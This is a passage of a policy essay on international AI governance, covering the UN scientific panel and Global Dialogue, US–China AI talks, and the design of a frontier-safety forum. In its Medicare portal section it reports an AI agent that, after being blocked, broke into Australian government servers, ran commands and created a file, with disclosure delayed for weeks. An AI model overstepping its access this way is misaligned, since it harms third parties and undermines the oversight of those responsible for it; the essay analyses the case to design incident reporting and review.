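Panel members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution does not exclude people who work for AI companies. Some members may therefore assess their own employers' products. Excluding company employees would prevent this, but the panel would lose some of the people who know most about frontier systems, since much of the evidence never leaves the companies. People outside companies can have conflicts of interest too. Bengio founded a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI systems, and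 it could attract more money if governments became more worried about AI. The UN relies on disclosure and on the limit of two members per employer. It had a conflict-of-interest rule from the start, whereas the IPCC adopted its policy only after the embarrassment of the glacier error. But disclosure reassures outsiders only if they can read the declarations and see who worked on which passage.

### The preliminary report

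The panel published its first findings on July 1, 2026. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
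- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- management, governance and reliability

The report also describes how governments need evidence to govern AI well but may have lost the chance to act on it by the time it is clear. For example, if researchers need a year to establish that a kind of system is dangerous, and a legislature needs two more years to pass a law, a government that waits for proof will be regulating the systems of three years ago.

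This warning is sensible but hard to follow. The panel is in effect telling governments that they will not know the threshold in time and should act anyway, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players mostly failed to do. Governments that accept the warning may still disagree about how much to give up in response.

The report's breadth may also weaken its effect on frontier risk. A government that cares mainly about access to AI, or about protecting children, can cite one chapter and ignore the rest. A narrower report would have been harder to read selectively, but many developing countries would have had less reason to read it.

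### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. Published attendance counts differ. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 attendees, a figure taken from the UN's website. Companies, scientists and campaigners took part alongside governments, as they do at the Internet Governance Forum. The organizers grouped the discussions into thematic clusters.

With nearly 170 states present, each had little time to speak, so the Geneva meeting was better suited to stating positions than to examining them. If each government had spoken for five minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than 14 hours, and the UN's usual meeting hours allow about 12 in two days. The Structured Expert Dialogue on climate change had almost three times as long for a much narrower subject.

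In September the co-chairs published their own summary, not a text negotiated by governments. The UN reproduces an extract that lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it. The second is that divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. The third is that governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The extract refers to risk only in general terms and does not mention systems escaping human control or helping people make weapons.

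The written statements show more disagreement than this list does. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the G77 and China, and no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The blog concludes that a global approach based on human rights divides governments.

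That may be true, but a missing phrase is weak evidence for it. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, so its silence in Geneva can hardly mean it rejects the idea. Uruguay, as a member of the G77, joined a statement without the phrase and then used the phrase in its own. Joint statements leave out whatever the members can't agree on, so they are a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

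The statements offered little on frontier risk. Many participants wanted governments to coordinate their rules to some extent, but according to EJIL: Talk!, they hardly discussed which forum should prevent AI development from endangering peace or security. According to the blog, real commitments are most likely on wider access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access. Nearly every government wanted access, as at the New Delhi summit.

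### Did the panel change what governments said?

The first Dialogue is a poor test of whether the panel taught governments anything, because it opened five days after the panel's report came out. Most delegations had probably already drafted their statements. The UN's page for the report also offers the full text only in English and French, and just the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, so officials who work in those four languages had less to read.

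Where positions can be compared over a longer period, governments seem to have agreed in 2026 on roughly what they had agreed in 2025, except for the parts closest to frontier safety. Resolution 79/325 listed human rights, compatible rules, gaps in capacity and AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" among the subjects for discussion. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence cover much the same ground and repeat those six adjectives in the same order. But the resolution also listed safe and trustworthy systems and human oversight, and neither appears as an area of convergence.

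China's language has been stable for longer. An initiative its government published in October 2023 already called for AI to remain under human control. Xi Jinping used nearly the same words with President Trump in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's leaders may well believe this, but they did not learn it from the panel.

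The United States did not soften its position on international rules either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the meeting with Xi, fourteen months after Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, that regulation could hamper innovation. Some civil servants may have read the panel's report and changed their minds, but so far this does not show in what their leaders say.

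### What governments have to agree on in 2027

The second Dialogue will be harder. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), it will take place in New York on May 3–4, 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding 2024 agreement in which governments first called for the panel and the Dialogue.

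In Geneva the co-chairs could describe where views converged in their own words, and a government that disagreed could ignore them. This time governments have to accept the wording. That gives delegations a reason to answer one another's arguments, which Ulbert and colleagues found matters in negotiations. It also lets any determined government hold up the text, as a few have done with the IPCC's schedule. The first co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which leaves very little that everyone agrees on.

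The most likely result is a text close to the four areas from Geneva. A text that named a specific danger would be more informative. Ministers did this in Seoul when they recognized that AI might evade human oversight. If nearly all UN members accepted the same point in 2027, it would show a change in what governments were willing to say, and China's acceptance would be new. But it would not prove that governments had learned the point from the panel.

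The panel's next annual report is supposed to inform the New York meeting, and the Center on International Cooperation, in its post, hopes that the panel will serve as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations. The publication date therefore matters. If the report comes out a few days before the meeting, as in 2026, governments will have settled their positions without it. Three months would give their experts time to read it and ministries time to debate it, and researchers could compare what each government submitted to the consultations before and after its publication.

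### The road to the US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until May 2026, when the two governments agreed to discuss AI risk again.

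Officials who handle trade took the next steps. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, 2026. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

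Xi visited Washington later that week. As the visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had produced no formal agreement on AI, although before the leaders met, American officials had announced plans for an incident line. The announcement of an agreement came a day later. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

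The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the name probably doesn't signal a narrow focus on systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese announcement refers only to AI.

The agreement is a notable change from Vance's speech in Paris. The same administration was still in office, so turnover is a much weaker explanation than it was for the contrast between Harris and Vance. Some American officials may have become more worried as AI systems became more capable. They may also have wanted something to announce at a summit that was mostly about trade. In either case, the new dialogue can't have caused the change, since the change came first.

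### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. A week earlier, Bessent had said the AI talks there were meant to get the two sides to share methods of testing AI and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

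The leaders discussed AI, but it is unclear whether their officials held the planned round of the dialogue. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but the account mentions neither a round of talks nor the channel. Bessent told an American broadcaster the next day what the trip had achieved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the channel either. Officials may have met without announcing it, and such a meeting could have been productive, but neither account indicates that they settled how the channel would work.

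Bessent did describe one result, on military AI. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower. If a drone chose and struck a single vehicle by itself, that would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Later in the same interview Bessent spoke only of major operations, so the presidents may have agreed only to the narrower promise.

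A promise limited to major operations would barely constrain either side, since no president is likely to let software start a war on its own. It would have some value because it would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but Downs and colleagues would still call it shallow. Beijing has not clearly confirmed the promise. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI in general but not armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

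*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's account does not contain the phrase. BigGo Finance adds that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. A guardrail against something neither side has defined would be hard to enforce.

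The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centers abroad that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who thinks the main danger comes from the other side's AI has not reached a shared view of the risk, even if both sides use the word "safety". The presidents may have another chance to discuss the channel in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

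### What is known about the incident channel

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarized Bessent's position that either government should be able to use the channel to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. Public statements at that point did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Much is missing compared with the International Health Regulations, which also rely on governments to report their own bad news.

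| Question | International Health Regulations | US–China channel, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| What should a government report? | Events that may be an international health emergency | "Serious" incidents involving its own models, with no published threshold |
| How quickly? | Within 24 hours of judging that an event qualifies | Promptly, with no published deadline |
| Who receives the report? | The World Health Organization | The other government, with no named office |
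| What happens next? | WHO assesses the event and may declare an emergency | Not public |

Some of this may exist in private, and there are reasons not to publish everything. If a threshold were public, each side would know how large an accident the other could conceal without breaking its word. But the companies that run the models would be the first to notice most incidents, so they need to know what to report and to whom.

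A government would also have to want to use the channel. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake. American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing will discover the intrusion and take it for an attack, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. If they say nothing, the expected harm is 10 units. Warning Beijing would do 5 units of harm, through embarrassment and what it reveals about the system. It would also make certain that Beijing knows about the intrusion, so if Beijing doesn't believe it was an accident, the United States suffers another 100 units. Warning Beijing is better only if the chance of disbelief is below 5 percent.

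Chinese officials have some reason to doubt the warning, since an American spy agency caught inside a hospital network would also call the intrusion an accident. American officials could make the warning more credible by sending the system's logs for Chinese experts to check. But if the logs revealed enough to raise the United States' loss from warning from 5 units to 8, the chance of disbelief would have to be below 2 percent for the warning to be worthwhile.

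The calculation is very different if the other side will probably discover the incident anyway. If the chance of discovery is 60 percent, silence has an expected loss of 60, and a warning is worthwhile as long as the chance of disbelief is below 55 percent. Governments will therefore probably use the channel to report large, visible accidents but not many of the small ones, even though experts could learn the most from small accidents while there is still time to fix the cause.

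Past crises also show that a hotline may go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and using the line regularly for minor matters would build that habit. It would also give each side a record by which to judge the other's honesty, which would do more than anything else to make disbelief less likely.

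### Nearly all states or only two

The UN Dialogue and the US–China talks can teach governments different things. At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, delegates can find out what some 170 governments want, which Levy calls diagnostic learning, and small countries without their own safety institutes can get a scientific assessment they could not have produced themselves. Governments will not learn much there about what is happening inside the leading AI companies. In the US–China talks, officials could tell each other a good deal about that, including which tests work and which incidents frightened them.

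How much the two governments will tell each other probably depends on the subject. Neither gains if a criminal group uses AI to make a biological weapon, so their interests are close and their messages can be fairly precise. Each has reason to mislead the other about how capable its best systems are, and in Crawford and Sobel's model, talk between such parties may convey nothing. Testing methods fall in between, because a rival can also use a method for detecting a dangerous ability to measure its own progress toward that ability. A single agenda item called "AI risk" would combine all three subjects.

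A government can easily avoid stating its own position publicly in either forum. At the UN, it can join a group statement or speak only about development. In bilateral talks, it has to answer direct questions, but nobody else hears the answers. After Shenzhen, Bessent described a military agreement, but the Chinese account did not mention one, and the public had no neutral record to show which account was more accurate. In Geneva, anyone could compare the written statements, as EJIL: Talk! did, and see what each government had omitted.

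The two forums differ more in their power to act. Most of the states in Geneva have no frontier developer to regulate, even if they become convinced that frontier AI is dangerous. They could refuse to buy risky systems or press the governments that allow them, but both take time and require many states to act together. If the US and Chinese governments were convinced, they could order their own companies to stop within days. But they would also give up the most by stopping, so they would be harder to convince.

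The US and China might also agree on terms that suit them but leave other countries at risk. For example, they could promise to warn each other about an escaped AI system without promising to warn Brazil or Kenya, whose networks it might reach first. The public descriptions of the channel include no provision for warning a third country. Under the health regulations, governments send warnings to WHO, which can pass them on to every member, but the UN's Dialogue has no equivalent office to receive them.

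## How to design a forum on frontier AI safety

The US–China channel would warn only two governments of an AI accident, and the UN Dialogue has no office that could warn the rest. A forum on frontier AI safety could provide those warnings. It would also have to put evidence before the officials who decide policy and then find out whether it changed their minds, which few of the older dialogues did. Each design choice has a drawback, and some of the drawbacks affect the governments whose support the forum needs most.

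### Who attends

The working sessions should be small, perhaps 15 governments, so that delegates have time to press an expert whose answer they doubt, as delegates did at the Structured Expert Dialogue on climate change. Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing a core group by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over companies building the most advanced systems, its share of expert talent and its regulations. Under any sensible version of these criteria, the group would include the United States and China.

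A small group will look illegitimate to the countries outside it, and with some reason, because a frontier developer can harm countries that have none of their own. Those countries could elect a few of the 15 members, and any country that suffers a serious incident could join the review of it. This would make the group slower and less intimate, but harder to dismiss as an exclusive club.

Companies know the most about their own systems, so they have to be present when experts discuss the evidence. Velasco and colleagues would add the leading AI companies to the core group, or make them observers if only countries can be members. Observer status seems safer, because a company that helps write the conclusions can soften them. Companies should answer questions and correct errors, then leave before governments discuss what to do. Companies may be less candid with officials who are about to discuss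 regulating them.

### What evidence enters

Other governments have little reason to believe a government's unsupported account of its companies' systems. The forum should therefore agree in advance which tests every new frontier model must take, so that everyone notices when a result is missing. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions of campaign groups wrote after the first UN Dialogue, also calls for standard benchmarks to replace those that companies design.

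Incident reports should cover failed attempts as well as successful ones, since experts can learn from a near miss before anyone is hurt. But companies will hesitate to report anything that could lead to a fine or prosecution. Since the 1970s, American aviation regulators have addressed this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI scheme could likewise reduce the penalty for an incident that a company reports within a day, though some companies would then escape punishment they deserved.

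### Who writes the conclusions and who answers them

Independent experts should write the conclusions without needing government approval. The IPCC lost some of its most policy-relevant findings through government approval in 2014, and approval did little to bind the United States in 2018. Governments could have two weeks to correct factual errors, with their comments published alongside the text. Experts should not write about their employers' systems.

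Ministers could more easily ignore such a text, but requiring governments to respond publicly would recover part of what approval provides. Within 90 days, each government would say whether it accepts, rejects or needs more time to consider each recommendation addressed to it, and why. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights, other states similarly make recommendations to a country, and its government says which ones it supports. The civil society coalitions want governments to use that review to account for their AI policies too.

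A government could still accept every recommendation without acting on any of them. But when it explains a refusal, the experts learn which argument failed. If it rejects a testing rule because it doubts the test, better evidence that the test works might change its mind, but if it objects to the cost, more evidence about the danger may not help.

### Who keeps the records

Ministers in Seoul promised shared risk thresholds, but the promise lapsed and no one had to explain why. The UN Dialogue's attendance record is also unclear. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs cited 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The UN's website gives about twice that number. The two figures may count different things, such as people in the room and people online, but a permanent staff would have explained the difference.

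Velasco and colleagues considered letting each host administer its own summit, creating a fully independent secretariat, or keeping a small core team that works with successive hosts. They preferred the core team, which can keep track of earlier promises without becoming a large bureaucracy. But they would give each host final authority over its summit's results, so a host could quietly drop an awkward promise. The core team should therefore be free to publish a list of unfinished commitments without the host's permission. Ten people could probably do the work. The greater difficulty is political, because the governments on that list would also be paying the staff who publish it.

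### How often to meet

The best interval between reports depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. METR's usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, in the time human experts need, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. If the trend holds for t months, the horizon grows by a factor of

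2^(t/3.6).

The tasks that AI models can complete double in length 3.3 times a year, which makes them about ten times as long. A forum that published assessments every six years, as the IPCC did in 1995, 2001 and 2007, would be too slow. At this rate, six years would bring 20 doublings and make the tasks about a million times as long. Public models can already complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so they would reach tasks of about 14,000 years of full-time work. That forecast is absurd, and the trend will probably break long before then. But even if each doubling took three times as long, the tasks would still become about a hundred times as long between assessments.

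Evidence is also somewhat old by the time a report comes out. Suppose the writers stop taking new evidence two months before a full report and one month before a short update. The table shows how far the horizon would have moved just before the next report or update appeared.

| Schedule | Age of the latest evidence just before the next report | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
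| Every six years | 74 months | about 1.5 million times |
| Every year | 14 months | about 15 times |
| Every quarter | 4 months | about 2 times |

The doubling time matters more for this calculation than the exact horizon does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. With an error of that size, the horizon would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 in a year. The horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

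A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An official who reads only that the horizon has grown tenfold could misjudge how much progress that represents.

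Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does much worse in real work. At a standard of 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months. If real work stayed the same 18 months behind the tests, the forum would still need to meet just as often. But Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the forum could publish less often, though four months of data from one company is too little to plan around.

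Ministers should probably meet once a year, since they cannot travel every quarter and a yearly date gives them a deadline. Between meetings, experts should publish a quarterly update of a few pages, limited to new test results, new incidents and earlier findings that no longer hold. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the UN's scientific panel has started publishing briefs on single themes, a format that could be adapted. Small countries would still have trouble keeping up with four updates a year, which is a reason to keep each one short.

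The experts could also hold an extra session whenever test results show two doublings since the last ministerial meeting. At the current pace that would happen about every seven months, and less often if progress slowed. Relying on this rule alone would be unwise, because Kinniment and colleagues warn in their paper's title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

A serious incident should lead to an immediate review. The affected state or any three members should be able to start it, because a review that needed everyone's consent might never begin. Preliminary findings could come out after 30 days and final ones after 90, though this pace risks errors that a slower review would catch. The forum should also meet on a regular schedule, because if it met only after incidents, governments would not hear about a dangerous system until it had failed and somebody had noticed.

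### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

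The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and first tried, but failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information.

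| Date in 2026 (Australian time unless noted) | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 29 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 1 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 4 |
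| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 |
| September 23 (New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 4 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company then delayed telling Australia because it wanted to give a full account first. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that acting prime minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it. A forum could avoid this problem by requiring each company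 to declare in writing, at its regular meetings, whether it has any unreported incidents.

The agents had also accessed the websites of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI disclosed a break-in at another agency on October 2, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). A review that closed in September would not have included this later disclosure.

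### What a forum could have added

Under the forum's rules, OpenAI would have had 24 hours from recording the breach to send a preliminary notice to a named Australian office staffed day and night, its American counterpart and the forum's secretariat. Telling only the American office would not be enough, since a government may prefer to keep its companies' accidents quiet. The secretariat would then have warned the other members so they could search their networks for signs of the same agent.

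Under this rule, counting from August 12, Australia would have learned of the breach 28 days before OpenAI's email. The prime minister's office could have known 37 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and the review should focus mainly on that delay.

A panel of five outside experts could carry out the review, with no more than one from each of the two countries involved. They would need the agent's logs and interviews with OpenAI's staff, under a confidentiality agreement like the one the 2011 health committee signed. They would ask why the agent treated a blocked route as an obstacle to get around, what OpenAI's monitors were watching for, and who decided to wait for a full account. Unlike the health committees, they would also examine how individual governments acted, including why Australian officials took nine days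 to tell the prime minister's office.

The panel should also look at which incidents a company may decide not to report. Smalley and Greig write that OpenAI did not consider the incident at the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to meet its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age's timeline describes the same incident as a failed attempt to get non-public data. Other governments would want to know about such an attempt even if it did no harm, because the next one might succeed.

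The review might lead to recommendations like these.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | How to check it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an affected government within 24 hours of finding a likely breach, even if the facts are incomplete | AI companies | Compare the dates of discovery and notice for every incident that year |
| Name an office that answers AI incident reports day and night | Governments | Send an unannounced test message and publish the reply time |
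| Keep agents in training off the live internet, or monitor them so that staff can stop them at once | AI companies | Stage a break-in attempt against a decoy website |
| Report failed break-in attempts every quarter | AI companies | Have inspectors compare the reports with a sample of logs |

OpenAI has already acted on some of this. It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and said its current monitors would have detected the activity and alerted its staff. A decoy test would show whether the monitors work. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that the company also promised immediate incident reporting. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to work with the country on how developers and governments should "identify, disclose, and respond to" such incidents. Several governments would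 do better to work this out together, since each would otherwise have to negotiate with every company separately.

It would be hard to credit the forum with every reform that followed. The breach led to an Australian taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, all without an international forum. Reforms in countries the agent had not touched would be better evidence of the forum's influence. If Canada and Kenya opened round-the-clock offices within a year, and their ministries cited the review, the shock of the breach would be a less likely explanation.

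### How to measure learning

Organizers could measure what officials learn by asking them for forecasts before and after each session. Each official would privately estimate the probability of several events, such as an AI agent breaking into another government system within 12 months. The organizers would need a comparison group, because news could also change the officials' forecasts. They could create one by holding the same session twice and drawing lots to decide who attends first.

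Suppose 60 officials take part, with 30 attending the first session and 30 waiting for a later one. Both groups start with an average forecast of 20 percent. A month later, the average is 45 percent among attendees and 32 percent among those waiting. The news apparently accounts for 12 points of the rise, so the session added about 13. The true effect could be larger, since attendees may have told colleagues in the waiting group what they heard. With so few officials, the organizers would need to repeat the exercise over several sessions before relying on the result.

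Forecasts can also show whether officials learned something true. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Moving from 20 to 45 percent improves the score from 0.64 to about 0.30 if the break-in happens, and worsens it from 0.04 to about 0.20 if it doesn't. One event is weak evidence, but over 20 or 30 questions, a forum that spreads false alarm would make its participants' scores worse.

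Officials will not give honest forecasts if a newspaper might print them. The secretariat should publish only group averages and keep individual answers sealed or, better, anonymous. Some officials may still raise their estimates to please the organizers. Ministers are unlikely to take part, so the advisers who brief them would have to take their place. Asking participants and anyone who has replaced them the same questions a year later would show whether governments retained what the participants learned despite staff turnover.

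A public register of recommendations would track what governments do. Each entry would state who should act, by when, and what would count as completion, and would record the government's response and the result of a follow-up check. If officials' forecasts change but the register shows no action, they have probably learned something that their governments cannot or will not act on. If governments act while their officials' forecasts stay the same, tactical adjustment is more likely than learning, although the officials may have agreed with the recommendations from the start.

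### How this differs from published proposals

Velasco and colleagues were mainly trying to keep the summit series going. They proposed meetings between summits to track earlier commitments, much as a register would. They also wanted the core group to choose hosts two years ahead and keep in regular contact with the UN and the safety institutes. None of their six recommendations concerns measuring whether governments learn.

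The civil society coalitions were more concerned with who gets to speak. They found that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly in Geneva, and they asked for help with visas, confirmed speaking slots and stronger links with the AI summits. They also want governments to converge on shared approaches to incident reporting. Wider participation would help a forum hear about harms that companies don't report, but it would also leave less time to question each speaker.

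Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A forum wider than the US–China talks could develop those criteria using cases like the Medicare breach, which did not involve China. The two governments could then adopt them, so they would not have to agree on what counts as an accident during an incident of their own.

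Governments could try most of this without founding a new institution. The second UN Dialogue meets in New York in early May 2027, and the Geneva summit opens about seven weeks later. Both meetings could use the same body of evidence, published in February. The safety institutes could run the tests, and the Swiss hosts could ask ministers to respond to the recommendations in Geneva. But the United States and China, the two most important governments, are not listed as taking part in the institutes' latest joint tests, so the organizers would have to bring them in separately.

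### Secrecy and dependence on companies

Companies and governments will withhold some of the best evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving away information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies would have even more reason to withhold evidence in a forum where rival governments sit together.

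METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A forum should insist on the same terms. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Two teams could therefore examine the same material separately and publish whether they reached the same conclusion, though this would double the cost and the number of people who know the confidential material.

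Evidence that only the company has is harder to deal with. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI looked for it and reported it, though late. Even Naam's case against the popular forecasts relies on what OpenAI and Google published about themselves. Governments can reduce this dependence by testing models themselves, protecting whistleblowers and setting up decoy websites that record any AI agent trying to break in. Decoys don't require any company's cooperation, but they can catch only the agents that find them. Companies should also have no part in choosing or paying the reviewers.

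### Theatre and absent governments

A forum can also become mere performance, where ministers announce promises they have already kept and companies get credit for attending. The register would make this more visible, but governments may tolerate a poor record for years if the meetings are pleasant and cheap. To prevent this, they could agree at the start that the forum will close after three years unless an outside review finds that it has taught participants something and that members have carried out a fair share of its recommendations. This rule might, however, close a forum whose influence was real but slow, as that of climate assessments may have been.

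The United States or China might also stay away. Dynamic Business reports that Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, and that neither the United States nor China had signed on. A forum without them could still get some cooperation from their companies. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, although Altman did not attend. A company has reason to answer a country's parliament when it has customers and a reputation to protect there.

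That pressure would be much weaker on a company with few foreign customers, and it would not affect systems that a government builds for itself. Washington or Beijing could also forbid companies to share what they know. The remaining governments could still agree on what counts as an incident, staff their contact offices and watch their own networks for break-ins. They could keep the forum open to American and Chinese technical experts, who may be able to attend when their diplomats cannot. But they could not stop a race, and they would learn little about how either government would behave in one.
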